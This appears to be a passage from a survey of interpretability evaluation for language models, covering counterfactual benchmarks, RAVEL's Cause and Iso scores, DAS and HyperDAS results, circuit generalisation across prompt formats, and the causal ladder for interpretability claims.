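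To generate a personal statement, the causal model first draws values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience. Each value depends on other concepts and on random noise. GPT-4o then writes a statement that expresses these values, following a template and a description of the author. It always outputs the most likely next word, so the same instructions produce the same text.

To create the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, the template and the author, change one concept, and recalculate everything that depends on it. In this causal model gender affects education and experience, so changing an applicant's gender may change those as well. GPT-4o then writes the new statement. If $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual text, and $f$ gives the probabilities that the screening model assigns to each outcome, the effect of the change is

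$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x).$$

Running the screening model on both texts shows the true effect of the change on that model. Toker and colleagues score explanation methods against this effect using error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the true one. Order-faithfulness measures how often the method's estimates correctly rank two changes by the size of their effect on each outcome, where guessing would be right about half the time.

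| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching methods look for a similar existing text in which the concept has the desired value and compare the model's predictions on the two texts. The best one still left plenty of room for improvement, and its error varied widely between models. The error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on it. The method may work well mainly when the model it uses for matching resembles the model it explains.

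On *LIBERTy*, asking a language model to rewrite the text did no better than guessing at the order of effects, although it had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, which CEBaB rewards. In *LIBERTy*, a rewrite has to reflect the causal model, including how much education changes when gender does. The rewriting model cannot know this from a single statement, so its poor score partly reflects a difference in how an effect is defined in the two benchmarks.

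Toker and colleagues call their reference effects "silver" rather than gold because the invented causal models are not meant to describe the real world. They found that the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B usually changed less in response to race, gender and age than those of the fine-tuned models, and they attribute this to training that discourages bias. But neither model had been exposed to the datasets, so there was no reason to expect either to reproduce the invented links between these concepts and the outcomes.

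The pattern also has exceptions. In the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the other four models did. In the job applications, race was among the three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but the best explanation method did not rank it in the top three.

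## Isolating one concept from the others

An intervention can have several effects besides the one researchers expect. The last of *RAVEL*'s four requirements, isolation, is that swapping the feature for one concept does not change the model's answers about other concepts.

Work on language models often calls this property disentanglement. The word comes from an older field, where it means something different.

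### Two meanings of disentanglement

Representation learning treats data as the product of a few hidden factors. For simple drawings, these might be the shape, its size and its position. In this field, a representation is disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor, so that moving the shape changes only one coordinate. To test for disentanglement in the causal sense, researchers instead change the representation and observe the model's answers. A network could be perfectly disentangled in the first sense and still ignore most of its coordinates, in which case changing them wouldn't affect its answers.

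Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee the first kind of disentanglement from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose the factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ are independent and there are at least two of them. Then infinitely many invertible maps $f$ exist such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

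$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, every new factor depends on every old one.

The simplest case is two independent factors that both follow the standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2},$$

which are also independent and standard normal. Anything that $z$ can generate, $u$ can generate too, with the same probabilities. A learner that sees only the data can't tell which pair is the real one, and a representation that tracks $z$ perfectly is mixed up with respect to $u$. The theorem extends this to distributions that don't look the same after a rotation, such as uniform ones.

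The proof doesn't rule out methods whose assumptions happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

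Huang and colleagues cite this work when they explain why PCA and SAEs did badly on *RAVEL*. The theorem supports that explanation only loosely, because it concerns independent factors, and a city's country and language are far from independent. SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at once, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that assumption about the data is good enough.

### The facts in RAVEL

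*RAVEL* tests the causal sense. It covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Kept for Llama 2 7B | Model's accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
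| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

The base input is always an attribute prompt, which asks for one attribute, either in a sentence or as an unfinished line of structured data. The counterfactual input can be another attribute prompt or a neutral entity prompt, which is a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity without asking anything about it. Neutral prompts make the test harder because the feature must carry the attribute's value even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

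Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate. For latitude and longitude, they accepted answers within two degrees. Because of this filtering, a swap rarely fails because the model would have gotten the fact wrong anyway, but the results cover only the facts the model recalls most accurately.

### Cause, Iso and their average

Let $E$ be the entity in the base input, $E'$ the entity in the counterfactual input $x'$, and $A_E$ the value of attribute $A$ for $E$. The proposed feature for $A$ is $F$. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the answer about $A$ to the counterfactual's value:

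$$\mathrm{Cause} = \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big],$$

where the base input $x$ asks about $A$. The Iso score covers inputs $x^*$ that ask about some other attribute $A^*$. There the answer should stay as it was:

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes. The final score, which the benchmark calls Disentangle, is the average of the two.

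Suppose a researcher proposes a feature for the continent and tests it on two cities and three attributes, with these invented results:

| Base input | Value taken from | Right answer after the swap | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo | Asia | Asia |
| Tokyo is in the continent of | Paris | Europe | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo | French | French |
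| People in Tokyo speak | Paris | Japanese | French |
| Paris is in the country of | Tokyo | France | France |
| Tokyo is in the country of | Paris | Japan | Japan |

The first two rows give a Cause score of 1/2. The language rows are right half the time and the country rows every time, so Iso is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The final score is (0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625.

### What doing nothing would score

A feature with no effect would get the last four rows of this table right and the first two wrong, for an Iso of 1, a Cause of 0 and a final score of 0.5. A feature that carried everything about the city would get the opposite result on each row and the same final score.

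On the real benchmark, doing nothing should score slightly less than 50%, because the model sometimes answers wrongly even without an intervention. The five accuracies above average 95.4%, so if Cause is zero, the score is half of that, or 47.7%. This figure is a calculation, not a published result, and it assumes that the two entities in a pair have different values for the target attribute. If both were in Asia, "Asia" would be the right answer with or without a swap.

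The detailed results in the benchmark's appendix fit the calculation. One method learned a mask over the raw coordinates. Its feature for the size of objects had an Iso of 98.0% and a Cause of 2.0%, so the swap did almost nothing, and the final score was 50.0%. Its feature for laureates' birth years had an Iso of 98.6% and a Cause of 0.3%, which average 49.5%. The result for size also supports the assumption about pairs. Size has only four possible values, so if pairs were chosen at random, at least a quarter would match, and an inactive feature would have a Cause of about 25% or more.

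*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) also applies Cause, Iso and their average to ontology axioms, which are formal statements about classes of things. A score near 50% needs the same caution there.

### Results on unseen entities

The results below are for Llama 2 7B, with test entities that did not appear in the training data. Each method chose a feature of the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The Cause and Iso columns are averages of the appendix's figures for the five entity types.

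| Method | Cause | Iso | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the full vector | – | – | 40.5 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| Multi-task mask | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 |

The adversarial probe looks for directions that, once removed, leave a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute.

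Replacing the full vector and swapping PCA components both scored worse than making no change would have. If the full vector carried everything about the entity, replacing it should score about 50%. It scored 40.5%, which suggests that some of the information is elsewhere, perhaps at earlier tokens of the name, so the swap often produces an answer that is right for neither entity. PCA did about as badly, probably because its best results mostly came from swapping as many components as possible, which is close to replacing the full vector.

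The SAE and the adversarial probe scored about one point above the estimate for doing nothing. Their features had effects, but their losses on Iso offset their gains on Cause. Only the four methods trained on interventions were clearly better.

Multi-task DAS has the highest final score because it leaves other attributes alone. It changed the target attribute as intended only about a third of the time, less often than ordinary DAS. On verbs, it had a Cause of 8.8% and an Iso of 90.2%, which again means it did almost nothing. It did much better on cities, scoring 73.4 to DAS's 62.1.

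The ranking therefore depends on how the two scores are combined. A harmonic mean is zero for a feature that fails completely on either. Applied to the averages in the table, it puts DAS first with 55 and multi-task DAS fourth with 47, though multi-task DAS would still rank first on cities. This comparison is a little unfair, since Huang and colleagues tuned every method for the ordinary average.

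### Training on the quantity being scored

Ordinary DAS learns a subspace by making swaps change the target attribute, and nothing in its training discourages side effects. Multi-task DAS adds a term for each of the other attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*).$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability after the swap. For the continent feature, the first term pushes the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" towards "Asia", and the others push the completion of "People in Paris speak" to stay "French".

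The method trained on this loss predictably came first, because the loss is a smooth version of the benchmark's score. The test entities are new, which rules out simple memorisation, and the method can only choose a linear subspace, which limits its ability to find structure that isn't in the model. Still, comparing it with PCA or an SAE partly measures the advantage of being trained to isolate a specified concept. Mueller and colleagues accept this for *MIB*, where they treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

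A stricter test would leave one attribute out of the loss. If a continent feature trained not to affect country or language also left latitude unchanged, that would be better evidence that it had isolated the continent, rather than just avoiding the side effects penalized in the loss.

### Attributes that would not come apart

Huang and colleagues found that a city's country and language were especially hard to separate, as were its latitude and longitude. Changing the features for one attribute in a pair also changed the other. All five supervised methods had this problem, including both multi-task ones, although they could separate language from continent.

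Agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because three of them were unlikely to separate country from language. DAS and the ordinary mask were trained only to change the target, which a feature that carries both attributes can do perfectly well. The adversarial probe is designed to remove everything that helps predict the language, and country is a strong predictor of language. Only the two multi-task methods were trained to keep the attributes apart.

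Their failure has more than one explanation. Both looked at one token and one layer at a time and could use only raw coordinates or linear subspaces, so the attributes might still be separable across several tokens or in a non-linear way.

The other possibility is that the model itself computes one attribute from another. Suppose a model stores only the country at the city's name and works out the language from the country when asked. Changing the country would then change the language too, so even a method that found the country feature exactly would lose points on Iso. The causal model that Mueller and colleagues use for this task gives each attribute its own variable and assumes that none of them affects another.

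Some evidence suggests that the answer varies within a model. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The same method separated the attributes much better at the later layer, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the lower score at layer 8.

Latitude and longitude need a different explanation, because neither determines the other and they are less correlated than country and time zone. The answers for both are numbers from a similar range. Llama may use a shared representation for a city's coordinates, or swapping a direction may disturb numerical answers in general.

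Continent and time zone also overlap in form, since many time zones have names such as "Asia/Shanghai" and the correct answer therefore often begins with the continent. Swapping the continent feature found by ordinary DAS changed the model's time zone answer in 62% of cases. Some of these changes probably occurred because the model uses the same knowledge for both answers.

The final score can hide these problems because Iso is an average over five other attributes. On unseen cities, the latitude feature found by multi-task DAS had an Iso of 91.4%. If longitude accounted for all the errors, longitude would be wrong in 43% of swaps, almost as often as latitude changed correctly (47.6%). The full table of effects between pairs of attributes is more informative than the average.

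### When one attribute entails another

A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way around. A perfect score is still logically possible, because a model could store the two separately. After a swap of the country alone, it could output that Paris is in Japan and in Europe. These answers contradict each other, but each would be correct on the benchmark.

If a model derives the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent. It might still be possible to change the continent alone, if the continent has its own direction within the representation of the country. Continent features should then be better isolated than country features, and the results fit this. On unseen cities, Iso was 67.3% for continent and 30.1% for country with DAS, and 92.1% and 82.7% with multi-task DAS. Country had the lowest Iso of the six attributes with both methods.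 But country is also closely tied to language and time zone, so these figures don't show that its link to continent caused its low Iso.

Whether the side effect counts as an error depends on the purpose. Someone correcting a model's belief about which country a city is in would want the continent to change too. Huang and colleagues note that some benchmarks for editing facts take entailment into account, while theirs tests whether attributes can be separated. They also say that a feature with perfect Cause and Iso may not exist, and that learning which attributes are inseparable is itself a useful finding. Nobody therefore knows the highest score a method could reach. If a method scores 60 out of 100, the shortfall may be due partly to the method and partly to how Llama represents the attributes.

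### RAVEL's cities in MIB

*MIB* includes a smaller version of the task that uses Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B and covers only the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the base inputs are about the target attribute and half are about another one, so a single accuracy figure replaces the average of the Cause and Iso scores.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a useful baseline, a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one DAS uses. They also tested their own method, PSI, which learns a subspace from the model's probabilities for a list of possible answers, without needing the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

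| Method | Continent, Gemma | Country, Gemma | Language, Gemma | Continent, Llama | Country, Llama | Language, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
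| Mask on raw coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| PSI | 68 (80) | 54 (60) | 59 (64) | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

A random subspace should have little effect, so its scores are roughly those of doing nothing. They are above 50% for continent and language, probably because the two cities in a pair sometimes share a value. If a proportion $q$ of pairs share a value, doing nothing scores $0.5 + 0.5q$. The random scores then imply that about 22% to 24% of pairs share a continent, 10% to 12% share a language and at most 2% share a country, which all seem plausible.

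The SAE results look poor against this baseline. SAE features beat the random subspace by two or three points for continent and fell slightly below it for country and language. Without the baseline, the 64% score for continent might have looked like a partial success.

DAS remains ahead by 13 or 14 points for continent and 7 for the other two attributes. Its best layers beat the random subspace by a wider margin, at least 13 points in every column. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can be located and disentangled. This seems right for continent, but the evidence is weaker for country and language, which were hard to separate in Llama 2.

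PSI did worse than DAS in all six columns. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to PSI relying on the model's own probabilities, which were spread thinly over the listed answers. When a prompt asked for the continent, the correct answer had the highest probability of those listed only 43.8% of the time.

### A language feature that knew two languages

An average doesn't show which swaps succeed. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language of cities in Llama-3.1 8B. Only 14.3% of swaps on held-out data gave the expected answer, even though the method was designed for this task and the training data had five times as many examples about language as about the other attributes.

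To find out which cities the feature worked for, they linked two cities if swapping it between them gave the right answer in both directions. About 10% of pairs were linked. They then searched for large groups in which nearly every city was linked to every other. One group consisted of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a mixed group in which most swaps failed.

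Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the language by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. A feature with no effect may explain the result more simply. It would pass the test for two English-speaking cities, because swapping the language between them should leave the answer as "English". It would link exactly the cities that share a language, and the largest groups would be those of the most common languages. The 10% of pairs that were linked is also close to the 10% to 12% of same-language pairs implied by the random baseline in *MIB*, though the two studies may have used different cities.

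This is only a guess, but repeating the analysis without any intervention would test it. If the same groups appeared, the feature would have captured little about English or Spanish, and multi-task DAS would have found the trivial solution that scores 50% on *RAVEL*.

### HyperDAS and the option of not intervening

DAS needs someone to choose the token at which to intervene. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to make this choice. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can read the model's activations on both inputs. It then proceeds in three steps:

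1. It scores every pairing of a token in the base input with a token in the counterfactual input, along with the option of leaving each base token alone.
2. It adjusts a shared set of directions to produce a subspace for the attribute.
3. It swaps that subspace between the chosen tokens.

The option of leaving tokens alone created a shortcut. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude and the base input is a prompt for its country. The network could learn not to intervene when the two attributes differ. Iso would then be nearly perfect even if the subspace for latitude also contained the country. Sun and colleagues removed the shortcut by hiding the part of the base input that names the attribute.

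They tested the method on Llama 3 8B. The test prompts were new, but nearly all the entities had appeared in training, so the scores can't be compared with the unseen-entity results above. The Cause and Iso columns are again averages over the five entity types.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
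| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all entity types | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

HyperDAS improved on both parts of the score, using about 2.4 times as much compute as multi-task DAS in the one comparison Sun and colleagues report. However, it often read the attribute from one token of a city's name and wrote it to another. For names with three tokens, it usually read from the last and wrote to the second to last.

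This is a little suspicious, because if a concept is stored in a particular place, one would expect to read it and change it there. The symmetric version encourages using the same place for both by treating the two inputs alike, but it lost most of the improvement over multi-task DAS. It still did well on cities, and its performance dropped most on verbs. When one symmetric network had to handle all five entity types, it mostly learned to leave the answers unchanged.

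Another variant swapped whole vectors instead of subspaces. On cities, it scored 0.8% on Cause and 97.4% on Iso, for a final score of 49.1%. The network could only change everything about a city or leave it all unchanged, and it had apparently learned to do the latter.

HyperDAS learned highly similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, even though it could choose its own tokens. This makes it less likely that earlier methods failed only because they were applied to the wrong token. The evidence is limited, because HyperDAS builds all its subspaces from the same set of directions, and the subspaces for other city attributes were fairly similar too.

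## Generalisation to unseen entities and contexts

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on new prompts but mostly on familiar entities. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on what someone wants to know, and a method can pass one test of generalisation but fail others. One test is whether a feature works on new inputs to the same model. Another is whether a circuit found with one prompt format explains how the model handles a different format. A third is whether the best method on one model or task is also the best on others.

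### New cities and new prompts

Huang and colleagues divide *RAVEL* in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same prompt templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Training, either split | Paris is in the continent of |
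| Test, Entity split | Lima is in the continent of |
| Test, Context split | {"city": "Paris", "continent": " |

In the Context split, a method can succeed by memorising cities. The activation vector of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, more than the 3,552 cities in the benchmark. If each city were a single point in that space, some direction would almost certainly separate the European cities from the Asian ones, even at a layer where the model had not yet retrieved the cities' continents. A method that found such a direction might do well on Paris in a new prompt if Paris was in its training data, but fail on Lima if Lima was not.

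In the Entity split, a method can rely on familiar wording. The activation at a city's last token depends on everything before it, including any worked examples in the prompt. A feature could depend on those examples, and so work for Lima in a familiar template but not for Paris in a new one. Neither split tests a new city in a new template.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts | Difference |
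|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | −1.0 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | −0.4 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | −1.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | +2.1 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | −2.4 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 | +0.2 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | +0.8 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | +5.5 |

The methods rank the same on both splits, except that the probe and the ordinary mask change places. The two test sets may differ in difficulty. The first row gives a rough estimate of that difference, because replacing the full vector involves no training beyond choosing the layer. Relative to that row, multi-task DAS scored about 6.5 points higher when the test entities had appeared in training, and ordinary DAS about 1.8 points higher.

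Both methods learn a subspace, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why one gained more. Multi-task DAS also has to leave the other attributes unchanged, which may be easier to learn for particular cities than for cities in general.

The results for the country feature also vary by layer. In the early layers, swapping the features that multi-task DAS found rarely changed the answer as intended for unseen entities. Cause became fairly high from layer 8, and the final score peaked at layer 16 of 32. This is probably because the early layers mostly represent the name, and the model retrieves the country later. In those early layers, a method can learn which country goes with each training name, but this doesn't help with a new name.

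Alternatively, the country may be present in the early layers, but at another token. *RAVEL*'s experiments cover only the last token of the name, and the model has to combine several tokens for a name such as "San Francisco". Scoring the early layers on the Context split would help decide between these explanations. If the features did well there, the method probably memorised the training names.

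### Hidden tests in MIB

A held-out test set becomes less useful as researchers keep checking their results on it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be 3.7 points too high.

Mueller and colleagues score *MIB*'s leaderboard on private data so that researchers can't train on the test examples or choose the version of a method that happens to suit them. Researchers can use a public test set while they develop a method, then upload their circuits, or their featurisers and the places in the model where these apply. Frequent submissions could still leak some information about the private examples through the scores.

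In the Mary-and-John task, the private set's new names and objects also test generalisation, because a circuit that works only for familiar names should score lower. The other tasks leave less room for new content. Mueller and colleagues built the arithmetic data from every pair of numbers with up to two digits, so a question in the private set can contain a new pair but is unlikely to contain a new number. There are only 260 colour questions in total, so any private-set score on them is noisy.

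However, a private set can't correct a flawed score. For example, a circuit that favours the right name more strongly than the model does will probably do so with unfamiliar names too.

### One circuit and several prompt formats

Wang and colleagues described the Mary-and-John circuit as a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences where this algorithm should fail. One format inserts "Mary was happy" in the middle, so both names occur twice. The other adds a further sentence about Mary. The table shows how much higher GPT-2 small and the published circuit scored "Mary" than "John".

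| Times "Mary" occurs | Model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's preference weakened with each repetition, while the circuit's stayed strong. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to how researchers test circuits. The published circuit keeps the connections that carry information about the second "John" to its heads, and the ablation replaces the corresponding connections for other words with averages. Unlike the full model, the circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it suppresses only "John", which is always the wrong answer.

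Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new formats. All 26 heads reappeared in their old roles, and the two new circuits added only 10 and 20 connections, respectively, to the original 110. These circuits reached a little under 80% of the model's preference. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems right for the components, but the published explanation of the circuit did not generalise. The circuit got the right answers for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model, and the published algorithm can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

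The same attention head may do different things on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by wording. One of GPT-2's main name-copying heads appeared in both groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, the signal seemed to mark it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the cues were more general and concerned sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on them.

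Low overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes circuits for copying a repeated sequence, some found with common words and others with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections but worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. By contrast, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no connections in common. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They may be right, but low overlap alone does not show this, because circuits with different connections can still work on each other's inputs.

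A more direct test is to run the circuit found with one prompt format on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of prompt variants across three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. In the entity-binding task, the model must recall which object is in which box.

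| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A small but reliable shortfall also counts as a failure, but some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

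One-way transfer would make sense if one format requires everything the other does and more. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives another example from subject-verb agreement. Activations from other templates worked when researchers copied them into the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others. The circuit generalised better to new words than to new formats. It was 82% sufficient with unfamiliar subjects and 85% with unfamiliar verbs, compared with 83% on the original template.

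Searching for a circuit on a mixture of formats doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting circuit can cover many formats simply by containing several mechanisms. Llama-3.1 8B seems to use different circuits for addition and entity binding, since each circuit's faithfulness was below 0.15 on the other task. When Rai and colleagues mixed the two datasets, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits.

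Transfer may also help predict what a model can do. According to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models that did not engage their circuit for sums in digits almost always failed at sums in words, though engaging it did not guarantee success.

### Rankings on other models and tasks

*RAVEL*'s original results cover only Llama 2 7B, and Huang and colleagues advise rerunning the benchmark before choosing a method for another model. *MIB*'s version of the city task covers two other models, and DAS again outperformed SAE features on both.

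Rankings of circuit discovery methods are less stable. Eleven methods of ranking connections, including random ranking, have CMD scores (the distance between circuit and model) for both GPT-2 and Qwen on the Mary-and-John task. The rank correlation between the methods' scores on the two models is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Exact edge patching, which came first on GPT-2 and ninth on Qwen, causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation is about 0.9.

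How the methods compare also depends on the task. With Llama, integrated gradients over activations tied for first on arithmetic and on the Mary-and-John sentences. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.37, about twice the 0.18 for plain edge attribution (lower is better). Yet the two methods tied on the easy science questions with Gemma. The leaderboard is a sensible way to shortlist methods, but someone studying a new model would still need to compare the leading ones on that model.

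### Which evidence supports a general claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim more than their kind of evidence supports. They organise the evidence using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, a behaviour people try to bypass with prompts called jailbreaks.

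| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
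| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | It would have done so on this run | The same holds for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

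The ladder alone doesn't settle whether a finding will generalise, since even the top rung concerns a single prompt. Their demand that researchers define exactly what quantity they are estimating is more helpful here. An intervention study estimates an average effect over the prompts it used, and a different set of prompts may have a different average. The theory of transportability, on which Joshi and colleagues draw, gives conditions for carrying an effect over to a new population. In the simplest case, the effect depends only on some known property $z$ of the prompt, such as its format:

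$$\text{effect in the new population} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\, q(z),$$

where $q(z)$ is the share of prompts with that property in the new population. Suppose a swap works on 90% of ordinary sentences and 40% of prompts written as structured data. On a test set with 80% ordinary sentences, it will work 80% of the time. If only 20% of the prompts in actual use are ordinary sentences, it will work 50% of the time.

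This calculation needs an effect for every format, and it can't supply one for an untested format unless there is good reason to think the format makes no difference. The failed transfers between prompt variants are a reason to doubt that in general.

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about components, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random choices, change one head, and see what would have happened. Claims about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had seen the request as harmful, are harder to verify because researchers must first establish which activations represent the concept.

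### Errors left out of the test

Many benchmarks exclude inputs that the model gets wrong. *RAVEL* focuses on facts the model recalls correctly, and *MIB*'s causal-variable track drops an example if the model fails on either the base or the counterfactual input. Huang and colleagues explain that they want to understand why models succeed, and that methods might have different biases on wrong answers. This filtering can remove a lot of data. Gemma answers 65% of the addition questions correctly, so if its errors on the two inputs were independent, only about 42% of the pairs would remain.

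Evidence from circuits suggests that an explanation of a model's right answers may not cover its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences. When they replaced the activations of heads outside the published circuit with averages, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Because errors are rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on almost 99% of all sentences. There are only two possible answers, so the circuit answered correctly on about 85% of the sentences the model got wrong, when it should have reproduced the model's errors.

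The rarity of wrong answers in the data used to find a circuit does not fully explain why the circuit reproduces them less often than right ones. Gemma got 38% of the harder science questions in that data wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's right choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

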